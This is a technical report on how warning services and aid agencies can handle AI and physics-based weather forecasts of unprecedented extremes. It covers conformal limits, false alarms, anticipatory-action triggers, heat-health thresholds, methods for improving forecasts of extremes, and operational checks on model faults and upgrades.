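Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. The service takes forecasts for past days that the model did not train on, calculates how far the temperature exceeded each one, and sorts the results. With 99 such days, it adds the 95th smallest value to the new forecast to get an upper limit. If that value is 3 °C and the forecast is 40 °C, the limit is 43 °C. The temperature will stay at or below such limits at least 95% of the time, provided that the new day is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the days is equally likely.

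That guarantee has three weaknesses for unprecedented events:

- It is an average over all days. If records fall on 1% of days, the limit could be too low on every one of them and still hold 95% of the time overall.
- A limit that holds 99.9% of the time needs at least 999 past days.
- Under distribution shift, new days are no longer exchangeable with old ones. The guarantee then falls by up to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one outcome. If that distance is 0.04, a 95% guarantee becomes 91%.

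Some versions update the limit after each error, which helps with gradual warming but can't help with the first event of a new kind.

### Do false alarms stop people responding?

Weather agencies worry about the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it.

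Studies of actual behaviour disagree about the effect of false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in this share, called the false alarm ratio, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. Respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

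In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents who received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which struck North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little effect on whether residents evacuated for the second hurricane.

Deaths are a more direct measure than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as housing. The evidence does not justify assuming either that false alarms are harmless or that each one reduces trust by a fixed amount. The evidence also comes from American tornadoes and hurricanes, which people are warned about fairly often. Alerts may work differently for hazards a town has never experienced.

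A service can still calculate how much trust it could lose before a loose threshold stops being the better choice. In the earlier table, with a loss of 50, the loose threshold was better by 265 to 208. If everyone responds to alerts under the strict threshold, the loose one stays better only while at least about 80% of people respond to its alerts.

The wording of alerts may matter as much as their frequency. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, which covers the same problem for volcanoes, suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead of predictions that an event will happen. Fire-danger ratings already present risk this way.

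### Releasing aid on a forecast

Some aid organisations agree in advance to release money when a forecast crosses a threshold, a practice called anticipatory action. In 2025 they did so 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

Their thresholds are often far above 5%, and the cost-loss rule may explain why. *Future Fit* (Stephens, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that conservative studies find $1.30 to $3 of benefit for each dollar spent. If those figures describe cases in which the disaster happened, acting is worth the money only when the probability of disaster is above 77% for a $1.30 benefit, or above 33% for a $3 benefit. Cheaper steps, such as checking supplies, can start much earlier.

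Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, distinguish two reasons why a trigger can go wrong. The first is bad luck. If a fund pays out at a 75% chance of a flood and the forecast is reliable, no flood will follow a quarter of the payments, and the fund can plan for that. The second is that the probabilities themselves are wrong, which may only become clear after years of results. Wrong probabilities are more likely for events outside the training data. Thompson and Gibbins found that few aid groups routinely check how well their forecasts predict the quantity they act on, so these groups are poorly placed to detect such errors.

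The Philippines has had several serious misses. Its trigger uses a machine-learning model that estimates housing damage from ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of typhoon tracks. The model comes from 510, an initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross. Under the plan for 2021, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) would release up to $7.5 million if the model predicted severe damage to at least 5,000 homes. Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes that December, but the forecast did not reach the threshold in time. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer review of 510's typhoon model and its use in the Philippines* explains that the winds of both Rai and Goni, a typhoon the year before, strengthened rapidly less than 24 hours before landfall. The weather forecasts missed this, so the damage model could not have predicted the destruction.

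In late 2024, six tropical cyclones hit the country in five weeks. CERF reports that about $7 million meant for anticipatory action went to emergency relief instead. One partial activation protected 283 fishing boats before landfall, but UNICEF's cash payments did not start until December, after the storms.

The current plan has three triggers, described in OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

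| Trigger | When | Condition | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 3–7 days before landfall | Winds that could exceed 177 km/h | Once in 5.7 years |
| Action | At least 3 days before | Predicted destroyed houses reach a regional threshold | Once in 3.4 years |
| Observational | The last 3 days | A super typhoon, with winds of at least 185 km/h | Once in 4.5 years |

The third trigger is a fallback for storms like Rai. It cannot make up for the lost days of preparation, but agencies no longer have to wait for a new funding decision after the disaster.

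A trigger can also measure the wrong hazard. The Philippine Red Cross's separate trigger depends on wind speed, and Typhoon Kalmaegi did not meet it in November 2025. Most of the damage came from rain, floods and landslides, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Philippine Red Cross acts to protect people*. Super Typhoon Fung-wong met the trigger a week later. The World Food Programme, using 510's model, began sending cash four days before Fung-wong's predicted landfall and reached 210,000 people, according to its *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (Fung-wong's local name).

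AI river forecasts have helped to release aid in Nigeria. On 8 September 2025, a forecast of flooding on the Benue River triggered the release of $7 million under a plan that uses both GloFAS, a conventional system, and Google's Flood Hub. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) reports that aid reached about 350,000 people, and OCHA's *Nigeria* reports that the flood came as forecast. This is one success, and it is unclear how much the AI forecast contributed. WFP attributes the decision to release the money to GloFAS, which forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days.

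GiveDirectly's payments in Kogi show that a trigger is of little use without preparation. In a 2022 pilot, GiveDirectly could send money only after major flooding had begun. Before the 2024 season, it enrolled 38,000 people so that it could choose whom to pay once the forecast showed where the water would go.

Payments can also depend on very little data. Thompson and Gibbins describe a catastrophe bond, a form of insurance that pays when a storm meets set conditions. It paid Mexico nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced sum after Patricia in 2015. In both cases, readings from an amateur storm chaser strongly influenced the estimate of the storm's pressure. Thompson and Gibbins suggest payments that rise gradually with severity, so that a small error cannot make the difference between full payment and none.

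Most plans also assume that the trigger will be met about as often as it would have been in the past. Stephens and colleagues reviewed 40 plans and found that only 3% adapt their triggers to changing hazards. In South Sudan, flooding has been so extensive since 2020 that a threshold based on past return periods would release money every year. The Red Cross there now uses a trigger based on an extreme increase from the season's lowest flood extent.

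### Heat-health alerts

The temperature at which heat starts to kill varies from place to place because people, buildings and habits adapt to the local climate. Health agencies therefore compare daily deaths with past temperatures and set the threshold where deaths rise clearly above normal. France averages day and night temperatures over three days, and both averages must reach their thresholds. These are 31 °C by day and 21 °C by night in Paris, and 36 °C and 21 °C in Toulouse. A night forecast that is 2 °C too low can therefore prevent an alert even if the afternoon forecast is perfect.

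Deaths rise faster as it gets hotter, so an estimate based on the average forecast temperature understates the danger. Suppose a city can expect 3 extra deaths a day at 33 °C, 9 at 36 °C and 24 at 39 °C. If the three temperatures are equally likely, the expected number is 12, but using the average temperature of 36 °C gives only 9. An agency should calculate the deaths for each forecast in an ensemble and then average them. Two-thirds of the expected deaths in this example come from the hottest forecast, so a model that leaves out the hottest outcomes would greatly understate the risk.

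An unprecedented heatwave is outside the range of data used to build both the weather model and the curve that links temperature to deaths. If the hottest day in the health records was 38 °C, the figure of 24 deaths at 39 °C is an extrapolation. Power cuts or full hospitals could make the true number much higher. The curve also changes over time as people buy air conditioning or the population ages. The same temperature is often more dangerous early in summer, before people have adjusted to the heat.

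The right measure also depends on whom the alert is for. Thompson and Gibbins note that heat affects rural outdoor workers and older people in cities differently, so one index may not suit both. Some places have no threshold yet. Stephens and colleagues report that the government of Kyrgyzstan did not historically regard heatwaves as disasters, and that a lack of data on past harm makes such new risks hard to prioritise. An agency in that position could begin with a threshold from a city with a similar climate and population, and lower it if hospitals fill up before alerts go out.

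## Improving forecasts of events that have never been recorded

A network that underestimates unprecedented storms because it has no examples of them needs information from outside the historical record. That information can come from physics-based simulations, statistical assumptions about rare events or the equations of motion. Most of these methods have worked only in tests on simulated weather. Very large ensembles and blends of AI and physics-based forecasts also have results on real weather, but those tests did not separately evaluate events far beyond past experience.

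| Remedy | Strongest test so far | Cost | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated extremes in the training data | A detailed climate model standing in for a warmer future | Long simulations, then brief extra training | The network copies the simulation's errors |
| Rare-event sampling | A simplified climate model | Hundreds of simulations and many AI forecasts | The climate model gets rare events wrong |
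| Very large AI ensembles | Forecasts of a real summer withheld from training | Thousands of forecasts at about a minute each | All the forecasts share an error |
| Training that targets the tail | Toy problems and adding detail to rainfall maps | Little extra computing | The assumed tail is wrong, or the extreme appears in the wrong place |
| Hybrids that keep physical equations | Simulations of the past climate | Solving equations at every step | The learned part still has to extrapolate |
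| Blends of finished forecasts | Daily forecasts, including the 2026 hurricane season | Running both systems | The weights suit ordinary weather |

### Simulated extremes in the training data

A physics-based climate model can run for thousands of years and produce storms and heatwaves that nobody has observed. In 1,000 simulated years, a given place should have about ten 100-year events, while the 44 years of ERA5 data probably contain none. A developer can train a network on the simulation and then fine-tune it on ERA5 or recent analyses. Some AI forecasts are too cold on today's hottest days, and Landsberg and Barnes list adding data from simulations of the future climate among the proposed remedies.

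Gan Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that a network trained on a simulation can also learn the simulation's mistakes. The study covers climate emulators, which are networks that imitate a climate model using far less computation. Two of them had the same design, but one was trained on SHiELD, a physics-based American model, and the other on ERA5. The table compares their thresholds for the most extreme 1% of days over land, measured as departures from normal, with those in ERA5.

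| Source | Hottest 1% of summer days | Coldest 1% of winter days |
|---|---|---|
| SHiELD | 13% too extreme | 18% too mild |
| Emulator trained on SHiELD | 9% too extreme | 17% too mild |
| Emulator trained on ERA5 | Within 4% | Within 4% |

SHiELD also had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, depending on the threshold, and its emulator reproduced the excess. Most of this excess came from SHiELD being too warm on average over hot land. An error in the average should be easier to correct with real data than an error in the tail of the distribution.

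In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) tested such a correction on rainfall. They trained an emulator on a coarse climate model's simulations of the past and future, then fine-tuned it on the 1950–2015 simulation from a more detailed model that stood in for reality. The fine-tuning took 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 for the first stage. They then compared the emulator's output with the detailed model's simulation of 2080–2100, which was more than 3 °C warmer than that model's past and had yearly rainfall peaks about 30% higher.

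The emulator matched the detailed model's distribution of rain over land, including the heaviest amounts. In the tropics, the fine-tuned emulator's yearly peak rainfall rose by 7.7% per degree of warming, close to the detailed model's 6.6%, whereas the coarse model's rose by only 3%. The correction therefore held in a climate absent from the fine-tuning data. But the regional pattern of increases in extreme rain still came largely from the coarse model, so an emulator that is right on average could give the wrong trend for a particular city. The emulator also sometimes produced implausibly heavy rain beyond anything in its training data, so producing unprecedented amounts is not evidence of skill.

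This emulator generates typical days for a given global temperature and time of year rather than forecasting the weather from a starting state, so a weather model might respond differently to the same training. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with Microsoft's Aurora in which additional datasets generally improved the forecasts, but poorly matched ones worsened the forecasts of some variables.

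Coarse simulations also lack the small-scale features that cause the damage. Hakim and Agrawal propose using their artificial hurricanes as training data and have made similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes, but their model does not resolve a hurricane's core. A network trained on such storms might learn unusual tracks but still forecast winds that are too weak. For heat, *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) proposes a way to add the missing detail. A global climate model produces variations on an extreme event, and a program matches each one to a similar day among 8,000 detailed summers generated by a network.

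Researchers could repeat the FourCastNet experiment to test directly whether training on simulated cyclones helps a weather model forecast real ones. They would remove the strong cyclones from ERA5, replace them with simulated ones, retrain the model and check whether it forecasts the removed cyclones.

### Rare-event sampling

Simulations are an expensive source of rare events because most simulated weather is ordinary. An accurate estimate for a 10,000-year heatwave would take at least 100,000 years of simulation. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced the cost by using AI forecasts to decide which simulations were worth continuing. They looked for week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest in PlaSim, a simplified climate model:

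1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July from almost identical states.
2. Every five days, make 100 AI forecasts from each simulation for the first week of August. The average forecast temperature in the target region is that simulation's score.
3. Stop some of the simulations with low scores and replace them with copies of those with high scores, keeping the total at 400.
4. Change the surface pressure slightly in each copy so that the copies develop differently.
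5. Continue all the simulations with PlaSim and repeat the selection until August.

The researchers made no selection at the first three of the six checks, which gave the simulations time to drift apart.

Favouring hot simulations would exaggerate the probability of a heatwave, so the program tracks how many original simulations each survivor represents. A simulation's weight *w* grows exponentially with its score, and its expected number of copies is *w* divided by the average weight. Suppose four simulations have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, with an average of 2. The first becomes two copies, the second continues alone, and one of the last two survives. Each copy of the first counts as half a simulation, and the survivor of the last pair counts as two. If only the two copies end in a heatwave, the estimated probability is (½ + ½) / 4, or 25%, the same as if only the first of the four original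 simulations had ended in one.

PlaSim calculates all the weather in the result, and the AI model only guides the search, so a poor AI forecast wastes computing time but doesn't bias the estimated probability. The researchers ran 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations as a reference to check the method.

| Method | Return periods it estimated accurately |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary simulations | Up to about 50 years |
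| 400 simulations, selected by their current temperature | Up to about 100 years |
| 400 simulations, selected by AI forecasts | Up to 50,000 years, the limit of the reference |
| 50,000 simulations by the AI model alone | Wrong even for events that happen about once a decade |

The method was more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for a 10,000-year heatwave in the Midwest. For France, it also produced examples of such heatwaves more than 100 times as efficiently, but the gain in the precision of their estimated probability peaked at 25 times and fell to about 10 times for the rarest heatwaves. Extrapolating from 400 simulations with extreme value theory gave a range that contained the right answer but was up to four times as wide as the method's.

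Lancelin and colleagues do not address how well PlaSim's rarest heatwaves match real ones. Applying the method to a state-of-the-art climate model would give more realistic events, but the 50,000 simulations needed to check them would take too much computing power.

The method may be most immediately useful to a warning service as a source of test cases, since it does not itself forecast next week's weather. Wessel and colleagues suggest checking whether AI weather models can forecast simulated events that never happened in reality. Developers could start a model from the simulated conditions a week before a 1,000-year heatwave and compare its forecast with what happened in the simulation. A failure would be hard to interpret if the simulation's ordinary weather also differed from ERA5, so developers would need to score forecasts of ordinary simulated days as well.

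### Very large AI ensembles

AI models run quickly enough to produce thousands of forecasts, which can capture rare outcomes that a 50-member ensemble would probably miss. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) made 7,424 forecasts from each day of June to August 2023, then the hottest summer on record. They used 29 separately trained copies of a network whose training data ended in 2016, and started each copy from many slightly different states. One 15-day forecast takes about a minute, so the forecasts for a single starting day would take about five days if run one after another.

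In forecasts made ten days ahead, 5.8% of the observed land temperatures fell outside the range of the IFS ensemble, compared with 0.6% for the AI ensemble. Much of that improvement comes from having more forecasts. If an ensemble of *N* forecasts is perfectly calibrated, the outcome has a 2/(*N* + 1) chance of falling outside its range, which is 3.9% for the IFS ensemble's 50 forecasts and 0.03% for the AI ensemble's 7,424. The AI ensemble therefore missed about 20 times as many outcomes as an ideal ensemble of its size would. Adding forecasts could not remove errors that all 29 networks shared.

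To see how much hotter the summer could have been, the researchers took the temperature that only one in 1,000 of the AI ensemble's summer maxima exceeded. This level was at least as high as the observed maximum on nearly 98% of land. They also estimated the same level by fitting an extreme value distribution to the IFS ensemble. On about 31% of land, including most of Greenland and parts of Russia, Alaska and China, the AI level was clearly higher than the IFS estimate, typically by 1 to 3 °C. On more than a third of land, the IFS estimate was almost certainly higher, so neither method gives a safe upper limit everywhere.

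Risser and colleagues checked the plausibility of the extra heat in several ways:

- They used short forecasts from real starting states, which leave the model less time to drift into unrealistic weather.
- The ensemble's spread roughly matched its typical error ten days ahead.
- A 58-member version had a tail of nearly the same shape as the IFS ensemble's, though its average maximum differed in many places.
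- Station records from Greenland contained temperatures similar to those in the forecasts there.

These checks make the results credible as a group but cannot confirm any one extreme. The network also receives no information about soil moisture, which can determine how hot a heatwave becomes. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, by Paciorek and Cooley (2025), likewise found that an AI climate emulator produced extremes beyond ERA5's range, but its probability estimates are reliable only if it imitates real weather well. In the PlaSim climate model, where the true probabilities were known, 50,000 AI simulations did not estimate them reliably.

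The result for heat differs sharply from the result for Hurricane Lee, which was too weak in all 255 FourCastNet forecasts. Heat slightly above the record may need only a stronger version of a familiar weather pattern, while a Category 5 hurricane has a core unlike anything those networks had learned. A forecasting service should therefore test a large ensemble separately for each hazard before using it to estimate a worst case.

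### Training that targets the tail

Developers can also change what a network learns from the data it already has. The simplest way is to give errors on extreme days more weight. Suppose that, in a certain weather pattern, the temperature reaches 30 °C on nine days out of ten and 40 °C on the tenth. Training on squared error leads to a forecast of 31 °C. If errors on the 40 °C days count ten times as much, the best forecast becomes

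(0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 × 40) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 10) ≈ 35.3 °C.

The network's forecast is now closer for the hot day but more than 5 °C too warm for the other nine. Weighting also adds no information about days that reach 45 °C, so it relies on the assumption that the pattern learned from the hottest recorded days continues at higher temperatures.

Some recent models combine weighting with other changes. In *UniExtreme*, Ni, Zhang and Liu (2025) trained a network on labelled records of 18 kinds of extreme weather in the United States, but the network forecasts only one hour ahead. They also describe ExtremeCast, whose loss function uses extreme value theory to reduce smoothing, which can help with extremes inside the training range. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six deterministic AI models 10 to 15 days ahead and found that they generally caught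 fewer heat extremes than the IFS, largely because their forecasts were too smooth. Recent changes to model design and training reduced this problem.

Extreme value theory makes the stronger assumption that its formula for the tail still holds beyond the data. A network can learn how the scale and shape in that formula depend on the day's weather, so each forecast has its own tail. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that an ordinary network makes almost no assumptions about how the data arose, so its behaviour is arbitrary where it has no data.

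Engelke and colleagues separate two problems that a warning service can easily confuse. In the first, the weather going into the model is familiar but the outcome is unusually severe, and a formula for the tail of the outcome distribution can help. In the second, the input is more extreme than any in training, such as when the starting state already contains a record cyclone. Methods for the second problem need assumptions about how inputs and outcomes are related. One is that, with both on a standard scale, the typical outcome rises almost linearly with an extreme input. That may be reasonable for rain and river flow in some basins, but it could fail when water spills over a levee.

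Many generative models turn random noise into weather, and the type of noise can also limit how extreme their outputs are. Theory for one class of these models shows that bounded noise produces bounded outputs and Gaussian noise produces outputs with thin tails. Rainfall often has a heavy tail, so such a model could make extreme amounts too rare. Using noise with heavier tails helps with individual variables but does not guarantee the right combinations of them.

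Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, go further and impose the whole tail. Their training minimises

average error + *λ* × *W*₁,

where *λ* sets the balance between the two parts. *W*₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the distribution of the network's extremes is from one that the researchers supply. For samples of equal size, it is the average gap after sorting both. If the network's three daily rainfall peaks are 20, 30 and 40 mm and the supplied ones are 20, 35 and 65 mm, the distance is (0 + 5 + 25) / 3 = 10 mm.

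The researchers tested this by adding detail to coarse rainfall maps of the United States. They trained the network on only half a year of matching coarse and detailed maps, which contained none of the extremes of interest, but also gave it the distribution of peaks from all 25 years. The network closely reproduced the tail of the distribution, which ordinary training missed. However, it put some extremes in the wrong place or on days that had none, and its typical error rose by 8%. In a toy problem with one hidden peak, 20 training runs put the peak in widely scattered positions.

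The method therefore depends on already knowing the tail of the distribution, and any error in the assumed tail carries into the output. When Chang and Sapsis supplied a deliberately heavier tail, the network produced heavier rain to match. Emergency planners can use such maps to explore what a worse storm might look like, but forecasters cannot use them to decide which town to warn.

### Hybrid models

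A hybrid model solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes that the grid cannot resolve, such as clouds. The physical laws hold beyond the training data, but it is less certain that the network remains valid there. NeuralGCM, the best-known hybrid model, was among the models that stayed fairly close to physics-based results in the warm-ocean tests.

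Summer temperatures over land retain a memory of earlier conditions because dry soil keeps heating the air for weeks. Gan Zhang tested how well models reproduce this memory, which matters for heatwaves. Measured relative to memory over the ocean, summer land memory in NeuralGCM was about 97% of that in ERA5, compared with 54% in a pure network trained on ERA5. For northern land outside the tropics alone, the difference was not statistically significant. Both models lost about four-fifths of the link between past rain and later evaporation because neither tracks soil moisture. A hybrid's equations for the air do not supply this missing process, so it may still underestimate a heatwave that follows a long drought.

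The version of NeuralGCM in this test had a grid spacing of 2.8 degrees, about 310 kilometres, which is far too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. It also did not take carbon dioxide as an input, and it warmed only a third as fast as ERA5. The test used long climate simulations, so the results reveal little about how well a hybrid model would forecast an unprecedented storm a few days ahead. Retraining NeuralGCM without the hottest summers and then testing it on those summers would be more informative.

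### Blended forecasts

A blend runs the two kinds of model separately and combines their forecasts. It has the best record in daily use, since NOAA's hybrid ensemble outperformed both of its parts in initial testing and a bias-corrected blend gave the best hurricane intensity forecasts in the preliminary figures for 2026. Blending works because the errors of different models partly cancel. Averaging two equally good forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error by about 29%.

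AI models that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a physics-based model should help more than adding another AI model. Beucler and colleagues point out that AI models still depend on physics-based systems, so adding one also takes fewer extra resources than it seems.

The weights given to AI and physics-based forecasts determine whether blending them helps with an unprecedented event. Suppose a record flood occurs in 6 of 31 physics-based forecasts and in none of 31 AI forecasts. With equal weights, the probability is 6 in 62, or about 10%, and a town with a 5% warning threshold gets a warning. If the service gives the AI model 90% of the weight because it is more accurate on ordinary days, the probability falls to about 2% and the town gets no warning. A service that fits its weights to past scores could set a minimum weight for the physics-based forecasts and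 raise that minimum when the forecast is close to or beyond the local record.

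## Running the system and detecting when it should not be trusted

An AI weather model can fail on an unprecedented storm and still produce a realistic weather map. In the cyclone experiment, all 255 FourCastNet forecasts for Hurricane Lee predicted a storm that was far too weak, and their agreement made the error look like confidence. Realistic output also helps to persuade forecasters, since *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports that forecasters value physically plausible forecasts and recognisable weather patterns as well as good scores. A warning service therefore needs checks that do not depend on how a forecast looks. Several are practical to run every day, but none is reliable on its own.

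### Distance from the training data

One check measures how much the current weather differs from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general method, called out-of-distribution detection. A program calculates a score *s* for each input and flags the input if

*s* ≥ *λ*,

where *λ* is a threshold. The score could be the Mahalanobis distance for a few variables that matter for the hazard. If a service sets *λ* at the 99th percentile of scores from ordinary days that the model did not train on, it will get three or four flags a year even if nothing unusual happens.

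Distance from the training data is a poor guide to error, however. In January 2025, a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast broke records at several weather stations. ECMWF's researchers knew of nothing clearly like it in ERA5 or their own analyses, yet ECMWF's AI model predicted the storm ten days ahead, earlier than its physics-based model did. The researchers chose this storm as a showcase, so it does not show how often AI forecasts of unfamiliar weather succeed. GraphCast, by contrast, forecast much too little rain for five storms well within the range of its training data.

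The check can also come too early, because the starting state may be quite ordinary five days before a record flood. A service could check the forecast weather as well, but that fails if the model forecasts a storm more like those in its training data than the real one. FourCastNet's forecasts for Lee would probably have passed this second check, because they showed a cyclone of ordinary strength.

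In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) propose scoring how unusual the input and the prediction are as a pair. For example, a record cyclone in the input and a sudden weakening in the forecast could be a very unusual pair even if the forecast is unremarkable by itself. Their score correlated strongly with prediction error on many scientific datasets, including satellite images and brain scans, but a score that correlates strongly with error can still miss the few worst errors. A good test for weather would be to apply the method to the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones and count how many of the failed forecasts it flags.

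An alert should stand even when the system flags the weather as unfamiliar. AI models underestimate extremes more often than they overestimate them, so a flag is a reason to call in a forecaster or lower the alert threshold. A service that discarded flagged forecasts might have lost its earliest notice of the Gulf Coast snow.

### Disagreement between models

If two models each miss a share *p* of events, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

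*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two models each miss 40% of events, both miss the same event 16% of the time when their errors are independent, but 28% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to miss the same record-breaking events, so adding a second AI model protects less than one would expect from its own score. When a physics-based model forecasts a record and the AI models do not, the service should take the forecast record seriously.

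ECMWF's AI and physics-based forecasts can also agree and both be wrong, because they start from the same analysis. If a hurricane is too weak in that analysis, it may be too weak in both forecasts. A forecast that starts from another centre's analysis, such as NOAA's, is a better check for this kind of error.

The spread of the AI ensemble AIFS ENS is on average larger than its error for a range of variables, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, this happens between days 2 and 8 of the forecast. A wide spread can therefore be normal for this system, so a service should compare it with the usual spread for the same season and lead time.

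### Broken physical rules and sudden jumps

For a time, ECMWF's single-forecast AI model predicted rain day after day at certain fixed points, including one in the Fens in England and another in southern Mongolia, under high pressure and cloudless skies. The predicted amounts were typically 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach about 25 mm, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. The rain appeared in only some runs.

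ECMWF traced the fault to soil moisture, which had been weighted too heavily in training. The network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain. Developers cut the weight of soil moisture by a factor of 100, retrained the model and introduced the new version in July 2025. ECMWF was able to track and explain this error, although Eco-Business' *The part Chinese AI could play in predicting extreme weather* says that errors in AI forecasts cannot be tracked and explained.

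A simple check for rain without cloud would have caught this fault in dry weather. On rainy days, the false rain seems to have added to the real rain, and ECMWF found it harder to detect. The check would therefore be least effective in wet weather, when a flood service most needs it. The balance between wind and pressure was no better as a test for failed cyclone forecasts, because successful forecasts violated it too.

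Sudden changes between successive forecasts can also expose a fault, as the false rain's coming and going might have done. But a jump may be a correction, as in ECMWF's river forecasts for Straimont, and a steady forecast can be wrong, as the IFS ensemble's was for London's record heat. When an AI forecast jumps, a forecaster can check whether the physics-based forecast moved the same way after the same update. If both moved, new observations are a likely cause, but if only the AI forecast moved, the forecaster has more reason to suspect the model.

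### Faults that have nothing to do with rare weather

Most faults that agencies have documented affect ordinary days. The table lists examples from ECMWF and NOAA, including two in ECMWF's physics-based model.

| System | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF single AI forecast | False rain at fixed points | New version in July 2025 |
| ECMWF AI ensemble | False patterns beyond day 10, mostly over high ground | Under investigation |
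| NOAA single AI forecast, first version | Worse forecasts of cyclone strength | New version in July 2026 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | Errors in soil moisture | Emergency fix in May 2025 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | Errors near the ground in thick fog | Fix prepared |

NOAA knew about the weakness in its model when it put the model into operation, and insideHPC reported it at the time. ECMWF was slower to tell users about the soil moisture problem. It made the emergency fix on 14 May 2025 and apologised in July for not announcing it sooner. ECMWF attributes the fog errors to a bug in how its physics-based model represents mixing near the ground, so a physics-based backup needs monitoring too.

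The data can also fail to arrive. CommodityWX's *ECMWF 12z Delays* (2025), a log kept by a company that passes on forecasts, shows that ECMWF was completely inaccessible at 12:27 p.m. US Eastern time on 12 February 2025. The forecast based on noon UTC conditions began running about four hours later, after 9 p.m. UTC. An AI model that runs at ECMWF can't serve as a backup during such an outage. A national service could instead run a downloaded AI model on NOAA's analysis, but it should test this setup in advance because those inputs would differ from the ones the model learned from.

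Losing some observations is harder to notice than losing a whole forecast. Data assimilation fills every grid cell even when a satellite or a group of stations stops reporting, so the AI model still receives a complete starting state. A service should monitor how many observations went into that starting state, as well as whether the file arrived. In November 2026, members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) agreed to strengthen the standards and oversight for exchanging observations between countries (WMO, 2026).

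### When an upgrade changes the forecast

ECMWF had to upgrade its AI and physics-based systems on the same day in May 2026 because the old AI models performed worse when they started from the new analyses. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, describe two ways of training the new AI models. When the last stage of training used only the new analyses, the model either overfitted to five months of data or learned too little. Mixing in older analyses worked better.

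Even so, the new single forecast's errors for near-surface temperature were up to 30% larger in the Arctic than the old system's. The researchers checked each version against its own analysis, and the new physics-based model represents snow on sea ice differently. The deterioration was less evident when they checked the forecasts against observations, so part of it may come from the change in the analysis used as the reference.

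An upgrade can also break a correction that a service applies after the forecast. ECMWF's system for estimating rain at individual points relies on the share of rain that comes from convection, the rising air that produces showers and thunderstorms. The new physics-based model moves part of the rain and snow, usually 40%, from its convection formulas to those for large-scale weather. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) explains that this changed the meaning of "convective precipitation" in the output, and that ECMWF had to rebuild the correction. A national service whose own flood model was fitted to the old values could have kept running it and got the wrong amount of runoff, with no error message.

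Some users had little or no time to prepare for NOAA's AI upgrade in July 2026. It took effect with the noon UTC forecast on 27 July, and the National Weather Service issued its notice at 19:20 UTC the same day. The upgrade improved forecasts of rain and cyclone strength. But if a service had been adding 20 km/h to forecast winds because they were too weak, the same correction could now make them too strong.

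Errors in a forecast's data files can do more damage than errors in the forecast itself. After ECMWF's upgrade, the grid in its public AI data started at 0° longitude instead of 180° for about a day. Software that assumed the old layout instead of reading the file's coordinates would have put every forecast on the wrong side of the globe. Ensemble averages beyond day 10 were also missing at first. The ECMWF forum thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* shows that users reported both problems and ECMWF then corrected them. One user also found that downloading a few variables took longer than the six hours between forecasts. An automatic check on one known location, such as the temperature at the capital's airport, would catch the longitude error within minutes.

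A model can also become less accurate without being changed. Clare and colleagues found that ECMWF's AI forecasts improve when the models are trained on more recent analyses, which fits the drift towards past climates seen in other models. The training data for ECMWF's current AI ensemble end in 2024, so a service should repeat its local tests each year, even without an upgrade.

### Parallel runs, backups and records

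Before switching to a new model, agencies run it alongside the old one. According to an ECMWF presentation, the final test phase for its physics-based upgrade began on 19 February 2026, almost 12 weeks before the switch. ECMWF planned about one working month of testing for the AI models. In *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*, it advised users to review only test data from 14 April onwards, which left them four weeks to do so.

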